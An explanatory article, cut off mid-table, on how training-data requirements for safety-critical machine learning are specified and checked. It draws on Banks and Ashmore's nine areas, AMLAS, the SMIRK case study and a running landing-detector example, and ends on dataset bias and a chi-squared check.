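# Training-data requirements for machine learning: how bias, sufficiency, consistency, reliability, robustness and correctness are specified and checked

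## What are training-data requirements, and where do the criteria come from?

Training-data requirements are checkable statements of the properties a dataset must have before engineers use it to train a machine-learning system. For example, a requirement might set a maximum rate of labelling errors or a minimum number of examples recorded in rain. Inspectors can read the code that determines what a conventional program does, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Anyone who has to show that such a system is safe must therefore show at some point that the examples were good, which requires defining what "good" means.

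Part of the definition of training-data requirements came from checks that safety engineers already ran on ordinary software. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory rewrote those checks for data. They name nine areas in which a developer needs confidence in training data, including freedom from bias, sufficiency, correctness and self-consistency. The paper is a short position paper with no experiments, and it is not a standard, but it is useful because readers can check how the criteria were derived from the older software checks.

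### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the systems at issue use supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer attached. Each example is a pair: an input x, and a label y, which is the output the developer wants for that input. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out the usual formulation. A training set of n examples is

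T = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}

and the assumption is that some unknown function f links inputs to right outputs, so that y = f(x). Learning means finding another function, h, that approximates f. The input can be large (a single high-definition video frame holds over six million numbers) or as small as a handful of sensor readings. Each measured quantity in it is a feature. Where the labels name categories, the task is classification and the categories are classes.

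The developer picks a form for h with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In an artificial neural network, these are mostly the strengths of the connections between simple units arranged in layers. A loss function measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels. The training algorithm goes through the examples repeatedly, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, until the loss is low enough. The trained h is the model.

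Nobody in this process writes down a rule for telling one class from another. The loss measures only agreement with the labels in T, so training fits h to wrong labels as well as right ones. Where T has no examples, it does not constrain h. The developer wants h to generalise, which means performing well on inputs that were not in T. CPS-VO's *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, an abstract from a research network on cyber-physical systems, points out that no formal justification exists for generalising from a finite set of examples. Testing on fresh data gives evidence that h generalises, but not proof.

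*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work done before training into collection, preprocessing (which includes adding labels by hand), augmentation (making new examples from existing ones) and analysis. This work produces two datasets. The development team trains the model on one and sets the other aside for an independent team to test the finished model.

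### From requirement to code in conventional software

Conventional safety software starts from requirements at two levels. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, who runs Verocel, describes high-level requirements as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the rest of the system. Engineers refine these, making design decisions along the way, into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. Low-level requirements often contain formulae or pseudo-code, to leave as little as possible to interpretation. For example, "The software must tell whether an aircraft has landed" is close to a high-level requirement. A low-level requirement, invented here for illustration, might read, "Set the status to Landed once height has stayed below 1 foot and airspeed below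 10 knots for two seconds."

DO-178C, named in Romanski's title, is the aviation industry's guidance for software on board aircraft, which the standards body RTCA completed in 2011. It grades software from Level E, which has no objectives, to Level A, where a malfunction could be catastrophic, and each higher level requires more evidence. It has seven checks for low-level requirements, including traceability to the high-level requirements and compatibility with the computer that will run the code. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the document's implicit argument. It shows that objectives for low-level requirements start at Level C, but that these requirements must be verifiable only at Levels B and A.

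These checks guard against software that departs from its requirements, but they do much less to guard against wrong requirements. Holloway and Graydon write that if the software team is given bad requirements, following the guidance may simply produce a correct implementation of them.

A real case is the British Army Watchkeeper drone that crashed while landing at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. Watchkeeper had to be able to use unprepared strips, where its maker expected rough ground to break a switch on the wheels, so software inferred touchdown from altitude and acceleration, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). FlightGlobal reports that the crew had doubts about the laser altimeter over a wet runway and had overridden the logic that would have aborted the approach. In turbulent air, the computer then registered a touchdown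 while the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up, and the drone pitched nose-down, as it would to slow itself on the ground. The official *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) found that the computer had functioned "as designed but not as intended". IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* quotes that finding and reports that Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, judged the logic not fit for purpose.

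Engineers have a pair of words for the difference. Verification asks whether a system meets its stated requirements, validation whether those requirements suit the intended use. Watchkeeper's landing logic matched its design, so its failure was one of validation. (Machine-learning practitioners use "validation" for the repeated trials that a team runs while tuning a model, which is something else entirely.)

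### Data in place of low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore begin from five principles that earlier authors had distilled from software safety standards. Developers should identify safety requirements for the whole system, preserve their intent when breaking them down, show that the implementation satisfies them, find and deal with any hazardous behaviour the software introduces, and have confidence in all this in proportion to the risk. With machine learning, they argue, current practice can adequately satisfy only the first and last principles, because nobody can write the exact behaviour into low-level requirements. Better methods would not necessarily remove this difficulty, since machine learning would arguably be the wrong tool for a safety-related job if engineers could specify the exact behaviour.

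The training data, in combination with the learning algorithm and the model's structure, do determine the model's behaviour. Banks and Ashmore therefore propose treating the data as "an abstract form of the LLR" (low-level requirements). The premise has critics, some of whom deny that data are requirements at all, but anyone who accepts it can take each of the seven checks in DO-178C and ask what would achieve the same end for a dataset. The result is nine areas, D1 to D9, which the table compares with the original checks, R1 to R7.

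| Area of confidence in the training data | In plain terms | Original checks it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| D1. Relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | The examples show the behaviour that the requirement calls for | R6. Traceable; R7. Algorithmically correct |
| D2. Does not contain bias | The dataset does not differ systematically from what it should represent | R7. Algorithmically correct |
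| D3. Is sufficient | There are enough examples, and they vary enough | R1. Compliant with high-level requirements |
| D4. Is syntactically and semantically correct | Formats, units and ranges are right, and values and labels are true | R2. Accurate and consistent; R7. Algorithmically correct |
| D5. Addresses normal and robustness behaviours | Faulty, extreme and unusual inputs appear as well as ordinary ones | R1. Compliant with high-level requirements |
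| D6. Is self-consistent | Like cases carry like labels | R2. Accurate and consistent |
| D7. Conforms to standards | The data follow the rules that the project has adopted | R5. Conforming to standards |
| D8. Is compatible with the target computer | The data suit the machine that will run the finished system | R3. Compatible with target computer |
| D9. Is verifiable | Somebody can check the data | R4. Verifiable |

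Banks and Ashmore treat the last three areas as unchanged from ordinary software and say little more about them. They do caution that direct verification may not be possible for D9, because training data convey general behaviour.

### How much the mapping proves

Every original check corresponds to at least one area. Banks and Ashmore write that this suggests the areas are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

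Every R has a corresponding D, which shows that the translation dropped no old check, but this does not by itself show that every area is necessary. An area is necessary only if removing it would leave some check with no corresponding area. Four of the nine areas meet this condition. D1 is the only area that covers traceability, and D7, D8 and D9 are the only ones that cover standards, target computer and verifiability, respectively. The other five do not meet it. D3 and D5 both cover R1, so either could be removed, and the same is true of D4 and D6 for R2. Three areas cover R7, but one of them is D1, which has to stay anyway. A list of D1, D3, D4, D7, D8 and D9 would therefore cover all seven checks, but it would contain nothing about bias, robustness or self-consistency.

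Anyone building a landing system would want to keep those three. The case for them must then rest on what goes wrong in trained models when they are absent, rather than on the table.

Each entry may instead mark a partial contribution, so that algorithmic correctness needs D1, D2 and D4 together. This more generous reading may well be the intended one, but the paper gives no reasons for individual entries, and some of them are puzzling. For example, D1 (relating to the intent of the high-level requirements) is not listed under compliance with high-level requirements, where a reader would look for it first.

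Holloway and Graydon found that neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why its checks, taken together, should be enough. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why. No objective directly requires showing that low-level requirements are complete. D3 partly fills that gap for data, so it looks more like an addition to the DO-178C list than a translation of something already there.

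Holloway and Graydon placed the low-level requirements in the part of the argument that supports confidence, outside the main line from system requirements to working code, and DO-178C experts they consulted agreed. At Level D, software can meet the guidance with no check on low-level requirements, since developers also test the finished code against the high-level ones. Training data matter more, because they shape the model's behaviour without a programmer in between, so checks that were adequate as supporting evidence may not be enough for them. The nine areas also aren't graded, as the DO-178C objectives are, so they give a developer no guidance on how thoroughly to check for bias in a minor system compared with one that could kill people.

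Banks and Ashmore's mapping still supports the modest and sensible claim that when data replace low-level requirements, the old checks should continue to apply. Their conclusion that an assurance claim must address all nine areas "as a bare minimum" is stronger than the mapping can support.

Banks and Ashmore leave one group of concerns out of the nine criteria. They list the source of the data, its control, its "forensic auditability" and the amount of preprocessing as "meta-considerations", which add to confidence in the design without bearing directly on performance. In everyday speech, these are most of what makes data reliable: a dependable source, and protection from unrecorded changes. They seem to have been excluded because the starting point was the seven checks, which concern the content of low-level requirements. DO-178C covers version control, baselines and change records separately,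 under configuration management, whose objectives apply from Level D upwards. The separation is hard to maintain anyway, because when Banks and Ashmore explain why data from real systems should be correct (D4), one of the nine criteria, they appeal to a structured recording process and "strong configuration control".

### The landing detector

Banks and Ashmore illustrate their areas with an invented system, which also serves as the running example here. A medium-sized unmanned aircraft must detect that it has landed on an unprepared strip. Many aircraft use a weight-on-wheels switch for this, a sensor on the undercarriage that closes a circuit when the wheels take the load, but the designers rule that out because of the rough ground. Instead, they combine several sensors and use a neural network to classify the result. The makers of the Watchkeeper drone faced the same problem and solved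 it with designed logic. Banks and Ashmore do not mention Watchkeeper, but their fictional system closely resembles it.

The high-level software requirement specifies four inputs and four outputs. Vertical acceleration (Vert_Acc) and horizontal acceleration (Horz_Acc) come from a single inertial navigation unit. Height comes from a laser altimeter and Airspeed from an air data computer. The network must classify each set of readings as In_Air, On_Approach, Landing or Landed.

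The training data come from a light aircraft, not the unmanned one, landing on various surfaces in a range of conditions. Recordings are expensive, and few if any pilots will land with sensors deliberately set to fail. The developers therefore feed the recordings into a generative tool, which produces artificial examples resembling them, and train the network on both.

Banks and Ashmore give no quantities. The following figures are invented, purely for illustration. The light aircraft has made 1,200 recorded landings, and the developers describe the conditions of each under four headings:

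- surface: grass, gravel, sand or snow
- wetness: dry or wet
- wind: calm, moderate or strong
- slope: level or sloped

There are 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations of conditions. A labelled example might have a height of 300 feet, an airspeed of 60 knots and hardly any acceleration, with the label On_Approach.

In this example, the training data takes the place of low-level requirements. The high-level requirement does not specify when an approach becomes a landing. In conventional software, someone would write a threshold into a low-level requirement, and a reviewer could object to it. Here, the people who label the recordings decide where the boundary falls, one moment of flight at a time, and the network learns the boundary their labels imply. If two labellers place it differently, their disagreement may not appear in any document.

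### Four properties instead of nine areas

In the same year Rob Ashmore, this time with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of the University of York, published a shorter list of four properties that data should have. The three start from much the same premise, that data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model", but they draw on a survey of machine-learning research instead of an aviation standard. *Relevant* data match the behaviour wanted in the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system will work; a set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads. *Complete* data have suitable distributions and combinations of features across that domain. *Balanced* data have a reasonable spread within the set itself, especially in the number of examples per class. *Accurate* data are free of problems introduced by sensors, labelling and the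 software that handles the data.

Several of the nine areas merge in the four properties. Relevance covers the link to requirements (D1) and part of bias (D2), because Ashmore and colleagues treat systematic errors that favour a privileged group of users as a problem of relevance. The rest of bias falls under completeness and balance. Ashmore and colleagues' example of incomplete data is a set of animal pictures in which the background reveals the species, and their example of imbalance is a dataset meant for people of all ages in which almost everyone is between 20 and 40. A developer working from the four properties would therefore find bias under three of them, but not as a property of its own.

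Sufficiency (D3) and robustness (D5) mostly become completeness. Ashmore and colleagues divide the inputs a model could receive into overlapping regions: those expected in normal operation, those that arise when another part of the system fails, and those an attacker might craft. A fly on a camera lens belongs to the first region and a cracked lens to the second. Completeness has to be judged for each region. For the landing detector, a wet gravel strip would belong to normal operation and a dead altimeter to failure. Attacks get more attention than in the earlier paper, which mentioned data tampering only as one aspect of semantic correctness.

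Accuracy covers most of D4 and the little that remains of self-consistency (D6). Ashmore and colleagues expect human labellers to contradict each other in some cases, such as whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Banks and Ashmore had also worried about contradictions that come from the world itself, as when a very smooth landing in wet conditions produces readings that look like flight. Careful labelling can't remove these contradictions, and they don't clearly fit under any of the four properties.

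The shorter list does not treat conformity to standards, compatibility with the target computer or verifiability (D7 to D9) as properties of data. It does include the meta-considerations that the nine areas leave out, counting trusted sources towards relevance and configuration management towards accuracy. Unlike the nine areas, it also separates validation from verification. Relevance belongs to validation because it concerns real-world behaviour, and completeness, balance and accuracy are aspects of verification. By that division, a dataset for the landing detector could be complete, balanced and accurate as a record of light-aircraft landings and still be the wrong dataset for an unmanned aircraft that lands differently.

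The four properties are still in use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson repeat them almost word for word in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, a guidance page from the University of York whose title uses "sufficiency" to cover all four. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still build data requirements around them in a method for assembling the safety case of a machine-learning component. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, has its own list. For the balance property, Paterson and colleagues caution that equal numbers in every class would be ideal, but the cases that matter most for safety tend to be the hardest to collect.

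## How can a dataset be traced to a system's high-level requirements?

The four properties require data to be complete, but they do not specify which surfaces, distances or faults a particular dataset must contain. Those details have to come from the system's requirements. Traceability is the recorded link between the dataset and those requirements. An engineer can use it to find the data that serve a given requirement, or to find out why some part of the dataset is there.

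*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out one way to trace a dataset to a system's high-level requirements. AMLAS, from the University of York, helps developers assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

### From hazard to dataset

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several of the steps with a self-driving car that must notice people at a pedestrian crossing.

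1. Safety engineers work out how a wrong output could contribute to a hazard, such as the car hitting somebody, and write safety requirements for the whole system. Developers using AMLAS take these as given, because the wider safety case has to defend them.
2. The engineers allocate a share of those requirements to the machine-learning component. At 50 metres from the crossing, for instance, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Nothing at this step depends on the technology.
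3. Developers turn the allocated requirement into requirements they can measure on a model. Performance requirements might set an accuracy of at least 0.93 for detecting people and an error of at most 5 pixels in locating them. Robustness requirements might extend this to any pose and a defined range of lighting.
4. From these the developers derive data requirements, sorted under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A requirement on position, for example, is useless until somebody defines "position", so a data requirement might tell labellers to mark the part of the pedestrian closest to the roadway.
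5. The team produces three datasets, for development, internal testing and independent verification, and logs its decisions about collecting, processing and augmenting them.
6. The team checks the datasets against the data requirements and justifies every shortfall.

The safety argument for the data must then show that the datasets meet the data requirements, which step 6 addresses, and that those requirements are good enough that data meeting them could produce a model that meets its safety requirements. Developers support the second claim with a justification report, typically based on expert review and statistical analysis. This claim is harder to support because nobody can predict exactly what model a training algorithm will produce from a dataset. Hawkins and colleagues therefore claim only that suitable data make a safe model possible, and state that data alone cannot guarantee one.

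Step 3 can also lose part of the original intent. A driver told to look out for pedestrians relies on years of unstated knowledge. Developers have to replace that knowledge with explicit requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between the two a "semantic gap". They warn that leaving requirements implicit in the data is tempting but especially risky for rare events, such as most accidents.

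Developers sometimes have to trace a requirement to a written justification instead of to data. For example, a young child crossing in front of a fast car matters a great deal for safety, but it is impractical to record enough such events. The developers must therefore explain why the dataset is acceptable without them.

### SMIRK, a published example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, carried out the whole procedure and published the safety case, code and data. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that differ too much from the training images. The operational domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up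 to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Workshop participants identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal but leaves the driver able to brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which is somewhat less severe but gives the driver almost no chance to counteract it. The system safety requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". Borg and colleagues derived a requirement to identify pedestrians from the "if" and a requirement to reject false alarms from the "only if". They then added six performance requirements and four robustness requirements.

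To serve these twelve requirements they wrote twenty data requirements, most of them adapted from an earlier study of pedestrian detection. Some are very short:

- "All data samples containing pedestrians shall include one single pedestrian." (relevance)
- "The data set shall contain both positive and negative examples." (balance)
- "All pedestrians present in the data samples shall be correctly labeled." (accuracy)

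An outsider can trace SMIRK's distance requirement all the way to the dataset. The system must locate pedestrians up to 80 metres away to within 50 centimetres. A completeness requirement therefore specifies images at "all distances to crossing pedestrians from 10 m up to 100 m". The scripts that generate the data place crossing pedestrians at ten starting distances, 10 metres apart, and a plot of the finished dataset confirms that the range is covered.

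Borg and colleagues summarise the links in a traceability matrix, condensed here. Each number is how many data requirements they mark as at least partly addressing the requirement on the left.

| Requirement on the model | Relevance (of 7) | Completeness (of 7) | Balance (of 3) | Accuracy (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians less than 4 seconds from collision | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Reject false alarms unlike the training data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
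| Accuracy of 93% within 80 m | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rarely miss a pedestrian repeatedly in five consecutive images | none | none | none | none |
| Locate pedestrians to within 50 cm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Process at least 10 images per second | none | none | none | none |
| Work in every situation in the operational domain | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
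| Find pedestrians in any upright pose | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Find pedestrians of any size | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Find pedestrians of any appearance | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Borg and colleagues mark the limit on repeated misses and the minimum processing speed as unrelated to the data requirements. This is reasonable for speed, which depends on the network and the computer, but harder to accept for repeated misses. Whether the detector misses a pedestrian in several images in a row depends on what it has learned, and training examples of partly hidden pedestrians would surely affect that.

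The same requirement also has a different failure limit in its wording than in its test. As written, 99% of five-image sequences must be free of repeated misses, so at most 1% may fail, but the test tables allow 3%. On the verification data, 2.3% of sequences failed once the second network was rejecting unfamiliar images, so SMIRK passes the test but would not meet the requirement as written. One of the two figures may be a mistake. Finding such mistakes is a major purpose of traceability, and SMIRK's openness lets outsiders find them.

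The last four rows are identical in the original matrix too, down to the individual data requirements. Pose, size and appearance are different problems, so one would expect different data to matter for each. A mark in the matrix records that somebody saw a connection, but gives little indication of how strong it is. The upward traces can also be weak. The 93% accuracy figure comes from a worked example in AMLAS, and Borg and colleagues then confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach it. They do not derive it from an acceptable level of risk.

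The matrix has no column for the requirement that the dataset contain negative examples (images without a pedestrian). Borg and colleagues included the requirement mainly to match the earlier study and to forestall questions from safety assessors. During development, they found that adding images of cylinders was essential for the model to tell pedestrians from simple shapes, though these made up only 0.23% of the development data. The requirement is therefore directly relevant to ghost braking. They leave open how to specify negative examples for simulated data, where a scene contains only what a script puts there.

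A dataset can meet a requirement as a whole even when the part used for training does not. SMIRK's data must include every type of pedestrian in the operational domain, and the full dataset does. But the development data contain only three of the eight simulated people, with no child and no road worker. Borg and colleagues kept each figure in a single dataset so that later tests would use unfamiliar people. This makes the tests more demanding, and SMIRK still detected 99.4% of children within 80 metres. Under AMLAS, though, each of the three datasets should satisfy the data requirements, so a team that wants an exception for one should write it into the requirement.

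### Tracing the landing detector

The landing detector needs the same chain. Suppose the hazard is that the aircraft behaves as if it were on the ground while it is still flying, as Watchkeeper did. The requirement allocated to the detector is then not to report Landed while the aircraft is airborne, on any strip or in any weather within the operational domain.

To make this measurable, the developers might allow at most 1 in 100,000 airborne readings to be classified as Landed, and apply the limit separately to wet and dry strips. (This figure, like the data requirements that follow, is invented for illustration.) They could then write three data requirements:

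- Relevance: readings have the same format and sampling rate as those from the unmanned aircraft's own sensors.
- Completeness: the recordings include touchdowns, bounces and low passes in all 48 combinations of conditions.
- Accuracy: the label Landed begins when both main wheels have stayed on the ground for two seconds, as judged from video.

The dataset consists of the 1,200 recorded landings and the generated ones. Because the recordings come from a light aircraft, the team must explain in the log why they are still valid for a different aircraft, as AMLAS requires for any stand-in. To check the dataset, the team counts examples in each combination and has a second person compare a sample of labels with the video.

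Deciding which cases the data must include is the least mechanical step. Rob Ashmore's 2019 University of York blog post, *The importance of intent*, works through a similar problem. An airliner's thrust reversers should be available only on the ground, so a designer fits a weight-on-wheels switch to each main leg and requires both to close. Because a switch may be damaged, the designer also accepts one closed switch if its wheel is turning. But if a crosswind puts the aircraft down on one leg and the wheel slides on a wet runway without turning, neither condition is met. Asking what the requirement was meant to cover reveals these problems, and each gives a case to look for in the training data and to test in verification. Ashmore acknowledges that data for some failures may be difficult, or even unethical, to obtain.

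A recorded landing can be traced to a real event, such as an aircraft touching down on wet gravel on a known date, and the video can settle any doubt about the label Landed. A generated landing takes its label from the recordings that the tool imitated. If the tool softens the jolt in vertical acceleration, the result could describe either a gentle touchdown or a low pass over the strip, and there is no real event to check the label against.

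Some artificial changes to data are safe because their effect on the label is known. For example, Hawkins and colleagues note that rotating a chest X-ray by up to 15 degrees doesn't change the diagnosis. There is no comparable rule for how far an acceleration trace can change before Landed stops being true.

Artificial data can be easy to trace to requirements. Every image in SMIRK is artificial, but a script set each pedestrian's distance, speed and direction before the simulator generated the image. Landings that a flight simulator produced from a written list would therefore be easier to trace than landings from a generative tool that imitates recordings. The developers would still have to show that the simulator is realistic enough. Hawkins and colleagues call for them to record its configuration and show that its differences from the real world do not matter for safety.

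### Are training data requirements, or do they have requirements?

Banks and Ashmore treat training data as an abstract form of low-level requirements. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) take a similar view in a set of safety-case templates written for the same UK laboratory. They say that the data and the learning settings are the source of most, if not all, of the component's low-level functional requirements. They compare the data to a model built in the engineering program MATLAB, from which a tool automatically generates code.

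Comparing training to generating code from a MATLAB model is helpful, but it overstates how faithful training is. Engineers expect a code generator to reproduce the MATLAB model faithfully, but training does not reproduce its examples that way.

Under this view, reviewers check a dataset as they would check requirements, looking for ambiguous or inconsistent examples and for missing hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest grouping and tagging examples by the hazard they relate to, while keeping the tags out of training. They note that the tags can show that unusual cases are present and even tested, but not that the model handles them completely, because an engineer probably cannot trace an example to a specific response or line of code.

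Another view is that the specification is in the trained model. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as behaving like "a learned specification derived from data", so that a system can be wrong even when its code is correct. On this view, the data are only the source of the specification, and a team finds out what it has specified by testing the model.

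Romao and colleagues applied this thinking in a project with EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company. They divided the machine-learning work into "data stories", for obtaining and preparing datasets, and "model stories", for training and evaluation, and set acceptance criteria for each version of the model. Participants reported better communication and earlier warning of infeasible ideas, but they still struggled to turn machine-learning concerns into concrete requirements and to estimate effort.

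AMLAS starts from the idea that data encode requirements, but it also sets requirements for the datasets themselves. This gives an assessor a standard, independent of the data, for rejecting them. If the examples themselves served as the requirements, a wrong label would be a wrong requirement, and the assessor could check it only against a high-level requirement, which may be too vague for the assessor to spot the error.

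The difference matters when two labellers of the landing recordings disagree about when Landing becomes Landed. Reviewers who regard the labels as requirements would treat this as a conflict between requirements and resolve it before training. A team that looks for the specification in the model would test the trained network to see where it switches from one to the other. Under AMLAS, someone should already have written a labelling rule, and reviewers would check the labels against it. A team could do all three, but only the written rule gives grounds for calling a particular label wrong.

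The views also mix in practice. SMIRK follows AMLAS, yet one of its safety requirements is to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". This is circular, because the dataset partly defines the requirement that is supposed to help justify it. If the dataset left out road workers, for example, a road worker could count as input to reject. Describing the intended pedestrians and objects independently of the data avoids this problem, and SMIRK's other requirements partly do so.

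### What practitioners report

Interviews suggest that industrial practice has been much looser than any of these schemes. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed eight people from five companies working on safety-critical systems, and two academic researchers with industrial experience. They identified 17 challenges in six groups, three of which concern training data: missing guidelines for selecting data, an unclear operational domain and unsuitable safety standards.

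Four interviewees described a lack of guidelines, and some data selection followed habits that were not properly documented. Six said that requirements on variety, or criteria for completeness, were missing. One engineer had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should be collected in darkness, rain or snow. A requirement that images contain a road did not specify what kind of road. These are failures at step 4 of AMLAS, which should turn a general intention into something a person can check.

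Five interviewees found little help in the safety standards their companies used. One complained that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, did not cover whether data were representative. The complaint predates ISO/PAS 8800. The sample was small, and contacts at the companies helped choose the interviewees, so the study shows that these problems occur but not how common they are. Heyn and colleagues recommend a more systematic process for selecting data that links system requirements, completeness criteria and data requirements.

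Even a good trace can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about systems that let vehicles sense their surroundings. By "requirements debt" they mean the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements, which a team has to pay for later in rework. They describe several ways in which it arises:

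- Retraining changes what the model does while the documents stay the same ("semantic drift").
- New software arrives faster than engineers can validate it.
- A new sensor changes range or resolution, but the change does not reach every requirement and test that depends on it.

If the landing detector's altimeter were replaced with one that had a different sampling rate, the old recordings would no longer meet the relevance requirement. The safety case would look unchanged unless somebody followed the trace from the sensor to the data.

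Saeeda and Abraham suggest a debt register that lists overdue validations and gaps in compliance, together with version-controlled links between requirements, data and models. They have stronger evidence for the causes of debt than for the debt itself. Many of the remarks they quote describe changing sensors, software or regulations, and linking these changes to a named type of debt is often their own interpretation. They did not measure how much debt any project had, or what it cost.

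In *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025) offer a method for assessing datasets, meant for people with little machine-learning experience. It uses a goal model, which is a diagram that breaks a broad aim into smaller goals and the tasks that support them. This model is based on a literature survey and divides the aim of suitable data into quantity, quality, management and ethics. The user adjusts the importance of each goal to the type of problem and its context, then scores candidate datasets from 0 to 100, with 70 as the proposed pass mark.

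The approach was tried on two real projects. One aimed to diagnose anaemia from videos of fingertips. The plan for 100 participants scored well, but the team recruited only 80, including too few men, people with fair skin and people with moderate or severe anaemia. The model's evaluation of the actual dataset reflected these faults, and the project had in fact stopped after poor results. The other project forecast solar radiation. Two years of data were enough for one city but not for Najran, in Saudi Arabia, where months of readings were missing and rainfall had been unusual.

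In both cases the evaluations agreed with results already known, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than correctly predicting them would have been. A further drawback for a safety case is that the method starts from the type of problem and its context, and doesn't link hazards to particular data requirements. A single overall score could also let strong results on some goals hide a serious failure on another, whereas under AMLAS the team would have to justify that failure separately.

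## When is a training dataset biased, and how is bias found?

A training dataset is biased when it differs systematically from the conditions in which the system will work. This can happen even when the dataset traces to every requirement. Random errors, such as an altimeter reading slightly high one moment and slightly low the next, tend to cancel out over many examples, but a bias remains however many examples the team collects in the same way.

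Banks and Ashmore expect the landing detector's data to be biased because the aircraft will meet a wider range of conditions than the recorded landings could cover. They warn that the generative tool would amplify this bias. They also write that bias is hard to detect in data, though there are several ways to detect it in a trained model.

Outside engineering, "bias" usually means unfair treatment of groups of people, but a dataset can also be biased as a representation of the world. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely biased in this second sense.

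### Four faults with one name

A sample may fail to match the operational domain. For example, if light-aircraft pilots avoid flying in strong wind, the 1,200 recorded landings will include too few windy ones. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, call this selection bias. They also describe an easily overlooked bias in the negative examples, which show what a thing is not. When they tested car and person detectors on negative examples pooled from six image datasets, instead of each dataset's own, performance fell by about 20% for three of the datasets. Similarly, if the landing detector's training data includes no low passes over a strip, the network may not learn to distinguish them from landings.

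A label may be a poor proxy for what the developers want to measure. Suppose they label an aircraft as Landed from the moment the pilot brakes, because watching video of every landing is slow. Pilots brake at once on short gravel strips but let the aircraft roll on snow. The network then learns to classify an aircraft rolling on snow as not landed. Checking the labels against the braking rule would not reveal the problem.

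Measurement accuracy may differ between groups or conditions. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have produced racially biased readings because skin characteristics affect their accuracy, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. The landing detector's laser altimeter may similarly read high over wet ground because of spurious reflections. If the unmanned aircraft carries the same altimeter, those errors belong in the data because they will also occur in service. They become a bias if the aircraft's altimeter errs differently, or if the developers use recorded height to assign labels.

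A feature may also correlate with the label by accident. Suppose the pilots always landed uphill on sloped strips. An accelerometer in an aircraft standing nose-up registers part of gravity as horizontal acceleration, so Horz_Acc would have a steady offset in the data labelled Landed. A network that relied on this offset could misjudge an aircraft that had landed downhill.

The faults overlap, since the missing downhill landings are also a gap in the sample, but separating them is useful because they need different remedies. Recording more windy landings would correct a shortage of them, but more data would not correct the wrong label if the brakes were still used to assign it.

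### Comparing the dataset with a reference

The most direct check for a mismatched sample is to compare its distribution with a reference for the operational domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes the approach that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) anticipates. Under this approach, data are representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs. Applicants can assess this with goodness-of-fit tests, which measure whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance would explain. The developer must therefore first set a target distribution for each parameter. Such a target was missing for the engineers who told Heyn and colleagues that they did not know how much of their data should show darkness, rain or snow.

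A common goodness-of-fit test is the chi-squared test. For each category, it takes the observed count O and the expected count E, and adds up (O − E)² / E. Suppose that wind records from the strips where the aircraft will operate give the target shares below. (All the landing-detector figures in this section are invented.)

| Wind | Target share | Expected landings (E) | Recorded landings (O) | (O − E)² / E |
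|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40% | 480 | 660 | 67.5 |
| Moderate | 40% | 480 | 420 | 7.5 |
| Strong | 20% | 240 | 120 | 60.0 |

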